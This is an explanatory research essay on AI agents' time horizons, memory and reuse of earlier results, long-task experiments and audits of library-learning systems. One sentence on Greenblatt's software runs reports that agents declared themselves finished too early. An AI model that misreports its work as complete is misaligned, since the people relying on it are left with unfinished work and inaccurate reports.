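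### What a higher success rate means for the horizon

Reuse tests usually report a change in score, such as a rise from 50% to 60% when the agent has its store of earlier results. The logistic curve that METR fits to its results could convert this rise into a longer time horizon, and the curve's slope would determine how much longer.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* puts the average slope on its original tasks at roughly 0.6. This figure goes with logarithms to base 2, as *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* found by running METR's code. Each doubling of task length therefore multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. (With natural logarithms, the same slope is 0.87.) A rise in success from $p_0$ to $p_1$ on tasks of the same length corresponds to multiplying the horizon by

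$$m = 2^{\,d/0.6}, \qquad d = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% raises the odds of success from 1 to 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.41, and dividing by 0.6 gives 0.68. This ten-point gain therefore lengthens the horizon by a factor of $2^{0.68}$, or about 1.6.

The same rise in success lengthens the time horizon more when the slope of success against task length is shallower. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope of about 0.42 log-odds per doubling of task length.

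| Rise in success rate | Horizon multiplied by, at slope 0.6 per doubling | At slope 0.42 per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 55% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% to 60% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 50% to 70% | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| 80% to 90% | 2.6 | 3.9 |

Agents may not differ this much in slope. When METR tested different curves on groups of tasks left out of the fit, a single slope for all agents gave the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each agent seemed to add more noise than information.

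A bigger problem is that the slope varies between sets of tasks. METR found a much steeper slope on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming, so assuming a slope of 0.6 there turned modest differences between models into large differences in horizon. On Video-MME, which asks questions about videos, the length of the video hardly mattered. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from those scores would put its 50% point beyond 1,000 minutes. METR left such benchmarks out of its main analysis. A reuse benchmark made of office tasks could have either problem, and nobody can estimate its slope without knowing how long its tasks take people.

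Even with the right slope, the conversion assumes that reuse acts like a longer horizon, raising the odds of success by the same factor at every task length. If that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be far off. In the illustration above, at $q = 0.7$, the agent's real horizon falls only from 4 hours to 3.9. But someone who tested it only on 16-hour tasks would see success rise from 6% to 17.5% and conclude that its horizon had almost quadrupled, while someone who used only one-hour tasks would conclude that it had fallen by more than two thirds.

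The design of a reuse benchmark determines how much there is to reuse. If every later task needs something from an earlier one, $r$ is high by construction, and a large gain shows what the agent can do when its old work is relevant. METR's tasks are mostly unrelated, so the same agent with the same store might gain almost nothing on them. An employer would need to know how repetitive its own work is before applying either result.

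Modest gains would also be difficult to see in published horizons. An increase from 4 hours to 5.4 is about a third, which is smaller than the variation METR found for Opus 4.6, where reasonable choices of curve gave 50% horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cut the model's horizon by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of machine-learning tasks among them. Running the same agent on the same tasks with and without its store should remove some of this noise.

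### Forecasts about memory and continual learning

Some forecasters expect memory to do much more than double a time horizon. In online discussions of METR's trend, some argue that real continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training, would eliminate time horizons entirely. They see the context window as a weak form of continual learning, because an agent can learn from what it has just read or tried, and they take a visible limit on its horizon as a sign of how weak that learning is.

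The reuse formula similarly lets the horizon grow without limit as $r$ approaches 1, provided that $q$ stays above one half. But $r$ can approach 1 only if new tasks contain almost nothing new. A continual learner would presumably also get better at unfamiliar work, which would raise $h$, but the formula holds $h$ fixed. So the formula gives no reason to rule out the forecast, but it shows that a perfect memory for old results would not be enough to make it come true.

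A milder forecast is that horizons will grow faster as developers add memory systems to agents. Its supporters point out that people who can't remember past events are very limited in what they can accomplish. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time in 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months. A perfect store that covers half of all work would double the horizon once, which is equal to about 3.5 months of progress at that pace. Growth would stay faster only while $r$ or $q$ kept rising. Increasing $r$ from a half to three quarters would double the horizon again, and increasing it to seven eighths would double it once more.

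The same essay predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, with doubling times returning to seven months. It attributes much of the recent speed to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its scores, and describes continued expansion at that pace as unlikely. It lists better scaffolds and continual learning among the things that could prove this prediction wrong, but the effect it describes is indirect. Better agents would speed up research inside AI companies, and that research would lengthen time horizons.

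In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate AI research, Daniel Kokotajlo takes a different view and says AI companies might manage without human-level continual learning. Agents could keep huge file systems, and companies could regularly update their models' weights and quickly build new training tasks when an agent lacked a skill. He says that most supposed limits of current methods have not impressed him, but that continual learning and learning from little data are plausible exceptions. He thinks human-level continual learning could be only a few years away, though he admits that he doesn't know.

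The file systems are persistent stores like those modeled in this section, so Kokotajlo's suggestion depends partly on how reliably agents use them. Neither he nor the people who expect memory to lengthen or remove time horizons base their claims on a comparison of agents with and without stored results. METR did measure the past growth in horizons, but on agents that started every task afresh.

### Growth faster than exponential

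Exponential growth means that every doubling takes the same time. The AI Futures Project expects later doublings to come more easily than earlier ones, even before AI speeds up research. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length, which would make their time horizon infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. A more intuitive version of the argument is that an agent that can reliably do ten-year projects already has nearly everything it needs for 160-year ones, so the four doublings between them should be easy.

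A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a superintelligence is a finite system. Its horizon might go from 10 years to 100 to 10,000, but each of these is still finite. The project replied that exponentials are generally more common but that METR's trend should be an exception. The argument may also assume its conclusion. If steady doubling can't produce a superintelligence, perhaps current methods won't produce one. Training may get harder too, since an agent learning eight-month tasks might need longer than a two-month doubling time to finish a single attempt.

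Part of this disagreement comes from using two definitions of an infinite horizon. Under METR's 50% measure, an agent must succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. The other definition requires the agent to outperform people at any length, which is easier because people fail at long tasks too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses a version of the second definition, in which the horizon is the longest task at which an AI system is still more reliable than METR's human baseliners. It finds a doubling time of 1.9 months, against 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period, and suggests that AI could reach human-level horizons in roughly 2026 or 2027, with substantial uncertainty.

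Most of that difference in speed probably comes from defining the new horizon as the point where the AI system's curve crosses the human one. The curves have fairly similar slopes, so a small improvement moves the crossing a long way. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* gives a slope, using natural logarithms, of 0.56 for humans and around 0.8 for many of the AI systems. With those values, each doubling of the 50% horizon moves the crossing by $0.8/(0.8-0.56)$, or about 3.3 doublings. This is close to the measured ratio of 6.8 to 1.9, or about 3.6, so the fast trend doesn't require the underlying abilities to have accelerated.

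It is hard to tell from existing data whether doublings are getting easier. Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take $4/(1-0.9) = 40$ months. If each takes 5% less, they take 80 months, and if all take four months, the horizon never becomes infinite. But over the first five doublings, a 32-fold increase, the three cases take 16.4, 18.1 and 20 months. The largest gap is shorter than one four-month doubling, and the margin of error on an agent's horizon is often a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* found the same problem in the real data, where four reasonable models fitted the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

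The AI Futures model has a parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, that sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. According to a January 2026 METR note by Thomas Kwa, changing this parameter can move the predicted arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, between 2028 and 2050. Kwa accepts that there is a good argument that growth will eventually be faster than exponential, but he says there is little data on how strong the effect will be.

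The range is narrower with Kokotajlo's other settings. Switching from his preferred faster-than-exponential trend to a purely exponential one delays the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumes the recent doubling time of about four months, the date becomes 2030. He is not sure that his other settings should stay the same in these comparisons, because the time horizon an Automated Coder would need is uncertain. He asks whether a horizon of one month at 80% reliability would be enough, or whether it would need to be 100 years.

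Kokotajlo prefers the faster trend on theoretical grounds and doesn't treat the speed-up since 2024 as good evidence for it. Other benchmarks sped up too, including ones that nobody expects to grow faster than exponentially, and the expansion of reinforcement learning could also explain the speed-up. He also worried that METR might be unable to measure horizons by 2027, just when forecasters would need to know whether horizons were rising sharply.

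Kwa responded by building a forecast that doesn't use time horizons. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and assumes no faster-than-exponential growth in capability. Its inputs are computing power, the efficiency of AI software and the share of research tasks that AI can automate. Kwa considers the horizon too poorly defined to determine the growth parameter. He expects more precise estimates from directly measuring how much AI speeds up research. For now, he describes the assumptions behind his own parameters as "basically educated guesses".

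## Carrying results forward inside one long task

A long task can exceed the context window, so an agent can lose its earlier results before it finishes. The agent then has to continue from a summary, or a new agent has to take over using the files the first agent left. The estimates above combined every way reuse can fail into one number, $q$. Experiments on single long tasks measure some of these failures separately.

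An agent that fails a ten-hour task may have had a bad plan, lost an earlier result, or kept the result and misused it. A final score can't distinguish these causes, so researchers hold as much constant as they can. Some write the plan for the model or supply the earlier results. Others run the same problems twice and change only how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it.

### Errors that breed errors

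In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how long a language model can carry out a plan it is given. They gave the model a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, the correct replies are 12 and then −28. The model needs no outside knowledge and makes no choices, and the only result it has to carry from one turn to the next is the running total.

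They first tested open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. For a model that is 99% accurate on every turn, that chance would not fall below 50% until turn 69.

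Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to the total it had last reported, even if that total was wrong. This score fell as the run went on. The models made almost no errors when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the difficulty was in keeping a running total.

Models might get worse because the text in front of them gets longer, or because they imitate their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The smaller models did worse than at turn 1 even with a flawless history, so length has an effect. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. Three models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect after a flawless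 history but got worse as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and another wrong sum is likely after a column of wrong ones.

Models trained to reason in writing before they answer, as frontier models now are, seem to be unaffected by their earlier mistakes. Qwen3's thinking models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their previous answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer to those answers. If so, these models also can't save work by reusing earlier results.

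Something similar may happen in real agent runs. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for runs in which an early mistake led to more mistakes of the same kind. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They admit that deciding which steps count as correct on these tasks takes judgment, and an agent can also repeat an action because it cannot find a better one.

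When the researchers hid a model's old mistakes by showing it only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. But this works only because the latest total contains everything the next turn needs, and in most tasks an old detail can become important again. Asking the models to recheck the total at every turn was less successful. It helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra calculation filled their context windows sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

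The researchers also tested how many words a model could add up in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written reasoning, even the largest models they tried failed beyond six. These are all 2025 models. An agent that could run code would do the whole test with a short script. The test measures whether a model can carry out simple steps reliably by itself. It can't show whether an agent would have known which results to keep, since there is only one to keep, and it is given in the instructions.

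### Restating what matters

A result that is still in the context window can be of little use if it lies too far back. In *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay*, Lei, Ding and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B reason about 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for school students, and then pick out five to seven key insights for each, such as the area of a particular triangle. They then showed the model different parts of this material and measured how much probability it gave to the correct answer. Length is in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

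| What the model saw | Tokens | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its full reasoning | 16,731 | 0.512 |
| The insights alone | 236 | 0.387 |
| Its full reasoning, then the insights | 16,967 | 0.545 |
| Random text of the same length, then the insights | 16,967 | 0.127 |

The insights alone kept three quarters of the probability in 1.4% of the length, though some of them may simply have contained the answer. A summary therefore loses something, but restating the insights helped even when nothing had been lost. The last row shows that irrelevant text does harm, so keeping everything in context also has a drawback.

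Lei and colleagues think that distance is the problem. They used blank filler to lengthen the gap between an insight and the answer by 40%, then measured the model's attention scores, which affect how much it draws on each piece of earlier text. The score for the insight fell by 19.2% in Qwen3-8B but only by 3.3% in Gemma-4-31B. A lower score doesn't prove that the model used the insight less.

Their remedy, InsightReplay, has the model pause after a stretch of reasoning, list its main conclusions, and continue reasoning right after the list. Each new list can correct the one before. They tested this on all 24 combinations of six open models and four sets of problems in mathematics, science and programming, drawing 16 answers per problem. As a control, they told the model to double-check its work without making a list.

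| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens used, relative to plain reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 62.1% | 1 |
| Told to double-check | 62.7% | 1.12 |
| Insights restated once | 63.0% | 1.14 |
| Insights restated three times | 63.8% | 1.36 |

Three rounds helped in all 24 combinations, by 1.65 percentage points on average. Lei and colleagues attribute all of the gain beyond the control's, about one point, to restating. But three rounds also used much more text than the control. A single round is the fair comparison because it used about as much text as the control, and it scored only 0.3 points higher. The average gain from three rounds would also fall to 1.3 points without one result, in which an older model, R1-Distill-32B, went from 25.8% to 35.0% on 62 programming problems.

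So restating earlier conclusions probably helps a little, and more where a model has plenty of room to improve. Since the full reasoning stays in the context window throughout, we can't tell from these results whether a model could continue without that reasoning.

### Continuing from a summary alone

In *Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), a model reasons about a problem for up to 16,000 tokens, summarizes its progress in a paragraph or two, and discards the reasoning. It starts the next round with only the problem and the summary. After 12 rounds, it has done up to 192,000 tokens of reasoning, with only a small part of that in context at any time.

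The best-known result is that a model with 4 billion parameters rose from 40% to nearly 70% on the November 2025 problems of the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), with a budget of 512,000 tokens. To reach the higher score, the model reasoned for longer, worked from summaries, and received extra training in doing so. The paper's other results on the same problems separate the effects of these three changes. Every version except the one in the first row had a budget of 192,000 tokens.

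| Training | What the model saw in each new round | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | One round only, 16,000 tokens | 39.8% |
| None | Its last full response, to check | 46.7% |
| None | Its last full response, to refine | 50.0% |
| None | A summary | 56.7% |
| To check its last full response | Its last full response | 62.1% |
| To work from summaries | A summary | 66.3% |

The untrained model gained 7 to 10 points from the extra rounds when it could see its last full response. Replacing that response with a summary added another 7 to 10. Training then added almost 10 more, but it also helped the rival methods, and the summary's lead over the best of them shrank to 4 points. The rest of the rise to nearly 70% came from the larger budget.

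The model did better when it carried forward summaries instead of its full responses. Wu and colleagues suggest that the full responses made the context longer than any in its training and surrounded the useful findings with distracting text. Scores were lowest when the summary gave only the answer, and highest when it was two paragraphs or longer. Cutting rounds from 16,000 to 8,000 tokens did no harm, but at 4,000 the model often hadn't finished its attempt when the round ended. The summaries then contained too little to build on, and the model tended to start again.

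An experiment by Wu and colleagues bears on whether the summaries carried real progress or just gave the model more attempts. They collected problems that the untrained model had failed in 256 separate attempts, then ran it 16 times on each with summaries and a budget of 256,000 tokens. At least one run was right on 20% of the problems, and the trained model reached nearly 35%. Sixteen runs of 16 rounds make 256 rounds, so this was roughly the same amount of work as the separate attempts, but better organized. Some of the 20% may be luck, because the researchers picked the problems for those 256 failures, and another 256 separate attempts would probably solve a few of them too.

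The model carried forward fairly simple material here. An attempt at a contest problem fits into two paragraphs, unlike a code base. Most rounds ended with a complete answer, and the model most often used the next round to check it. That is closer to reviewing a short solution repeatedly than to building something large on top of earlier parts.

### When every earlier result counts

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) introduces a test that requires the model to remember all its earlier results. (OOD means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) The model has to reconstruct a hidden logic circuit one part at a time. Each part has its own switch and depends on three of 12 shared inputs. A part is on when its switch and all three of its inputs are on. The circuit's output is 1 if an odd number of parts are on, and 0 otherwise.

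At each step, the model knows the first $g$ parts and gets 32 examples of inputs and outputs, from which it has to find part $g+1$. That part's switch is always on, and all later parts are off. The output is therefore

$$y = \Big(\bigoplus_{j=1}^{g} a_j M_j(v)\Big) \oplus M_{g+1}(v)$$

where $v$ stands for the 12 inputs, $a_j$ is the switch of part $j$, $M_j(v)$ is 1 if all three of its inputs are on, and $\oplus$ is addition with $1+1=0$. Suppose that five of the known parts are on in some example. Five is odd, so they would give an output of 1. If the actual output is 0, then the new part must be on as well. Once the model has worked this out for all 32 examples, it can tell which three inputs the new part depends on. A mistake about a single known part reverses the conclusion for that example. There are 220 possible sets of three inputs, so a blind guess is right less than half a percent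 of the time.

Koplow and colleagues gave this test to two 2026 frontier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, with and without the ability to write and run code.

| Known parts | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

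Another four of Sol's requests ended in server errors. Without code, the models were close to guessing once they had to take 127 earlier results into account, even though the prompt listed all of them correctly and in order. This shows that a model can have results in its prompt and still be unable to use them.

The same held for programs in a further experiment with smaller Qwen3 models. After the models had solved a step by writing and running code, the researchers left the working program in the context window, gave the models the examples for the next step, and told them they could no longer run code. The larger model was right 0.4% of the time and the smaller one 0.2%, no better than chance. This suggests that when an agent has a library of functions, the benefit comes from running the stored code, and that rereading it is a poor substitute.

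The researchers supplied the earlier parts themselves and scored each step separately, so a model's mistakes never carried over to later steps. With a 98% success rate per step, a model that had to build on its own answers would have only a 0.6% chance of getting 255 steps right in a row. It could probably do better by testing each new part against the 32 examples, because a wrong part will usually contradict some of them. The test is also harsher than most real work, where few steps depend on everything that came before.

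### Engram, a relay of agents

These experiments all used puzzles with known answers. Engram, a system built at MIT, carries results forward in open-ended engineering work, as one of its developers describes in *Enabling Long-Horizon Systems Research*. An earlier system, Glia, had a single agent that designed computer systems by forming hypotheses and running experiments. The agent's reasoning got worse as its context window filled, and eventually it had to stop.

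Engram runs a series of agents, each starting with an empty context window. Each agent reads a short Research Digest, fetches what it needs from an Archive of old code, scores and logs, and runs its own experiments. Before it finishes, it adds its code, scores and logs to the Archive and writes in the Digest what it tried, what failed and why, and what to try next. The next agent never sees its predecessor's full history.

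One of the test problems was to copy a large data set from one cloud region to many others as cheaply as possible within a time limit. One run started from the obvious kind of solution, a cheap branching route, which cost \$772. An agent then tried to restate the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form of optimization problem, and the cost rose to \$1,104. A system that keeps only the best-scoring designs would have abandoned the idea at that point. The follow-up attempt failed outright, and the agent reported that it saw no opportunities. But a fresh agent read in the Digest why its predecessor had tried the new approach, cut the optimization problem down to a manageable size, and got the cost to \$644.

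Over ten runs, Engram's best designs cost \$662 on average, compared with \$706 for Glia. Three systems that repeatedly mutate code and keep the versions that score well averaged between \$719 and \$782. The published design by human experts costs \$626. With a stronger model, GPT-5.2, Engram averaged \$622.

It is harder to say how much of this is due to the Digest. Engram passed Glia's final level within its first 20 simulations, so it didn't win only by lasting longer. But some of the gain could come from starting again with an empty context window, whatever the notes contain. A series of fresh agents with the Archive and no Digest would be a better control than Glia, which differs from Engram in several ways. On three of the six other engineering problems in the post, OpenEvolve came within about 0.2% of Engram, although it passes on only code and scores, not the reasoning behind them.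 Perhaps written reasons matter most on problems like the cloud one, where the better approach looks worse at first.

### Cutting a project into pieces

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argued that the length of a project might stop mattering if a series of agents can carry it forward in this way. Once agents can do tasks of some length $T$, one agent should be able to split any project into $T$-hour pieces and hand them out. The commenter tentatively guessed that a $T$ of eight hours would be enough for most tasks, and expected the time horizon for well-specified work to "just go vertical" at some point.

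Splitting a long task into pieces helps only if the agent checks each piece and redoes the bad ones. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds at half of its eight-hour pieces, so without checking it has about a 3% chance of getting five right in a row. Under a constant failure rate, it has the same chance of completing the whole 40-hour task without splitting it. If the check is perfect and failures are random, the agent needs two attempts per piece on average, so it can finish a project of any length with about twice the work.

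Both conditions matter a lot. Suppose the check lets through one in 20 bad pieces, so that one in 21 accepted pieces is bad. The chance that every piece is good is still 78% for the five pieces of a 40-hour project, but only 0.2% for the 125 pieces of a 1,000-hour project. This assumes that nobody catches the mistakes later, which is too pessimistic for most projects. Failures also aren't always random. GPT-5 failed about a third of the tasks near its horizon on every attempt. If each piece has the same one-in-three chance of being one the agent always fails, the chance that it can complete all five is $(2/3)^5$, or 13%, and retrying won't improve it. The agent would have to divide the project differently.

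The argument is therefore strongest when checking is easy and reliable. Ryan Greenblatt reached much the same conclusion from experience in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). On such software engineering (SWE) tasks, an agent can write its own tests and then keep improving the program against them. It may get confused or make bad decisions, but it can use the tests to recover. Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas was between a month and several years, if the agent could spend about as much as a human would cost. That is around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected a factor of four. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter.

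He based this partly on his own runs. He set agents to work on two software projects that would take 3 to 30 person-years, and they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. The code was poor, and the agents often chose the wrong things to work on or declared themselves finished too early. He also gave them a machine-learning problem where the existing solution was already well optimized. They made only between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress on it, mostly because they weren't good at finding ideas and choosing between them.

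### The decomposed time horizon

In the discussion of Greenblatt's post, one commenter argued that a year-long horizon on such a task doesn't mean that the agent can work coherently for a year. For example, when the job is to rewrite an existing program so that it passes a given set of tests, a person who has never seen the project can pick one failing test, look up what the original program does, fix the problem and run the other tests to check that nothing has broken. After a few days, somebody else can take over. Many such people could finish the job together, though the commenter expected them to make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and to leave code that is hard to maintain. AI agents seem to produce rewrites with much the same faults. Searching for security holes can be divided just as well, since different people can look in different places.

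The commenter proposed measuring a task by the smallest $T$ for which an unlimited supply of people could do it if each worked on it for only $T$ hours, instead of by how long one person would need. The commenter guessed that the horizon on Greenblatt's tasks might be a few days or a week by this measure.

Greenblatt broadly agreed in his reply and made the definition more exact. An agent has a decomposed time horizon of one week if it has a 50% chance of matching a human team in which everyone works for a week and is then replaced. The team's total labor is capped at about 100 times what the task would normally take, because without a cap a team could complete almost any task by adding more people.

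For a project that takes one person 2,000 hours, or about a year, the cap allows 200,000 hours, which is 5,000 people for a week each. If every newcomer spent four days out of five learning the project, the team would need five times the normal labor, far below the cap of 100 times. Slow learning alone is therefore unlikely to push a project over the cap, so the decomposed horizon depends on whether a newcomer can do anything useful before leaving.

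Some work may be impossible to divide up this way. Greenblatt mentions software in which many processes run at once, and programs that depend on difficult algorithms. To build these well, somebody has to understand the whole and think of a good structure for it, and a hundred people who each understand a hundredth of it can't replace that person. METR's definition of a long task, as work that nobody can trivially split up, is meant to identify such tasks. The commenter expected agents to do much worse on them than on the tasks in Greenblatt's post.

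Greenblatt replied that agents may soon be unusually good at doing a long task in pieces, perhaps better than any person. They can learn to leave notes for their successors and to pick up the state of a project quickly. He thinks they are already far better than people at absorbing a complicated situation if somebody has written it down reasonably clearly. A human contractor needed over an hour to find his way around METR's repository. An agent that needs only a minute can hand over much more often, so work that would be hopeless for a team of people on short contracts might be feasible for a series of agents.

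That would help in practice, but it would make the measure harder to interpret. An agent might match the one-week team because it reads and writes notes well, even though it never works coherently for more than a few hours. Its decomposed horizon would then overstate how well it does on work that can't be handed over. On the other hand, Greenblatt thinks that an agent with a decomposed horizon of one week could speed up AI research a great deal, while one with an ordinary horizon of one week would matter much less. He doubts that the new measure makes practical effects easier to predict, and suggests instead reporting the ordinary time horizon separately for each kind of task.

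## Counting how often stored results are used again

The experiments above followed an agent's results through a single long job. To find out whether an agent also reuses results in later, separate problems, researchers can search its correct solutions for functions or lemmas it had stored earlier, and count those that appear in more than one solution. They leave out wrong answers because reuse in a wrong answer can't explain a gain in accuracy.

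A group at the University of Toronto has done this in three audits. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined two systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested LEGO-Prover again with other models. The group's 2026 study, described earlier, added a third system, AgentOptimizer. The developers of all three systems had reported clear gains. LEGO-Prover's score rose from 39.3% to 50% on a set of contest mathematics problems, TroVE's from 36% to 47% on questions about tables, and AgentOptimizer's from 53.8% to 62.5% on precalculus.

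### Three systems that build libraries

LEGO-Prover has two parts, which run side by side and share a store of lemmas. The prover turns English proofs into formal ones for Isabelle, a proof-checking program. It lists lemmas that might help, rewrites the English proof step by step, fetches similar lemmas from the store and writes the formal proof. If Isabelle rejects the proof, the problem comes round again, up to 100 times. Meanwhile, the evolver proves the lemmas on the prover's list and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. One of its instructions is to replace specific numbers with variables. (The lemma about powers of 2 and 3 shown earlier seems to have missed its turn.)

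For each math word problem or question about a table, TroVE writes 15 Python programs. Five don't use its library of helper functions, five must define and use a new helper, and five can call functions from the library, which the model sees in full. TroVE takes the most common answer, adds new helpers from successful programs to the library, and periodically deletes rarely used functions.

AgentOptimizer builds its library in advance. A model works through 20 training problems, and between rounds it adds, revises or deletes Python functions to improve its results. It can then call the finished functions as tools on 80 test problems. Any tool used in a correct test answer counts as reused because it was built during training.

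### Finding a lemma in a proof

By the rule given earlier, a lemma that appears in $n+1$ proofs has $n$ reuses. The audits search for lemmas either verbatim or by name. A verbatim search looks for the lemma's full text, so it misses a copy with even one added comment. A search by name finds lemmas that the model has reformatted, but it can also count a new lemma that has an old name.

Neither search is meant to find soft reuse, in which the model edits an old lemma to fit a new problem. For this, the Berlot-Attwell and colleagues audit of 2026 defines a soft-use score for a lemma $L$ and a proof $P$:

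$$\text{soft use}(L,P) = \frac{|\mathrm{LCS}(L,P)|}{|L|}$$

Both texts are split into pieces at the spaces. LCS, the longest common subsequence, is the longest list of pieces that occur in both texts in the same order, even if other pieces come between them. Suppose the stored lemma is `a * b = b * a`, which has seven pieces, and the proof contains `have x * b = b * x by simp`. Five of the lemma's pieces occur in the proof in the same order (`*`, `b`, `=`, `b`, `*`), so the score is 5/7, or 0.71. Extra text in the proof doesn't lower the score, because a proof should contain more than the lemma it uses.

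The score is crude. In this example, it drops by more than a quarter even though the proof uses the same fact with a different letter. Irrelevant lemmas also score well above zero, because Isabelle proofs have many words in common. In one proof, GPT-4o-mini solved a contest problem about the product of $2^{2^k}+3^{2^k}$. The stored lemma about this product scored 0.96, and a verbatim search would have missed it because the model had changed its name and a few brackets. But a lemma about the unrelated function $4^x+6^x+9^x$ scored 0.378, and one stating that $k^{12}=(k^6)^2$ scored about 0.7, although the proof used none of its methods.

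A score of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence of use, so the auditors compared two groups of lemmas that the same model had written for the same problems. The prover had seen only one group. If the lemmas it had seen resemble its proofs more closely than the unseen ones do, it probably drew on them.

### LEGO-Prover's single-use lemmas

The first audit used logs that LEGO-Prover's developers had released from their own GPT-3.5 experiments. The system had learned over 20,000 lemmas, and 1,233 of them were supplied to the prover in its successful attempts. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found one lemma that appeared verbatim in two proofs and none that appeared in three. When they searched by name, they found six lemmas that each appeared in two proofs.

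In 2026, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reported new runs with five other models. The table shows each model's total over three runs. Because of the cost, they ran GPT-4o on only a fifth of the test problems, and o3-mini and Qwen3 on a tenth.

| Model | Proofs found | Lemmas the prover saw | Used, by name | Used, verbatim | Reused, by name | Reused, verbatim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 20 | 75 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
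| Qwen3-14B | 22 | 83 | 54 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 121 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 212 | 721 | 231 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 189 | 583 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 0 |

The models could clearly use a stored lemma, since more than a fifth of the lemmas that the prover saw are named in at least one proof. But only four of about 1,600 are named in a second proof, and one of those, from GPT-4o-mini, is doubtful. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found that its name occurred in a faulty step that LEGO-Prover's correction software replaced before Isabelle accepted the proof.

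Only one lemma is reused verbatim. It states that $a^{mn}=(a^m)^n$, which is just what a library should contain. But a useless lemma ranks first by number of reuses. It defines $f(x)$ as $5x+4$ and then states that $5x+4=f(x)$, and it is the only lemma whose name appears in more than two proofs. Some of those matches may be accidental, because the lemma is named `f_x`.

The LEGO-Prover paper had already conceded that many stored lemmas can't be reused directly, but described them as very helpful reference examples. The soft-use scores test this claim. With a strict enough threshold, no lemma was soft-used in two problems, though 30% to 40% of the solved problems still showed soft use of some lemma. Comparing lemmas the prover had seen with those it hadn't gave the same result. The seen lemmas resembled a single proof more often, but were no more likely to resemble two.

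The auditors also looked for proofs that reused a lemma in different words. They used a language model to score how similar in meaning each lemma was to the proofs for which LEGO-Prover had fetched it, and found that the score dropped sharply from the most similar proof to the second. This is weaker evidence, because the best match always scores higher than the second best, and a lemma written for one problem will naturally be closest to that problem's proof.

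The step that fetches lemmas is partly responsible for the limited reuse. For some problems, LEGO-Prover fetched no lemma that it also fetched for another problem, so the prover could not reuse anything on them.

### Functions with many calls and little in them

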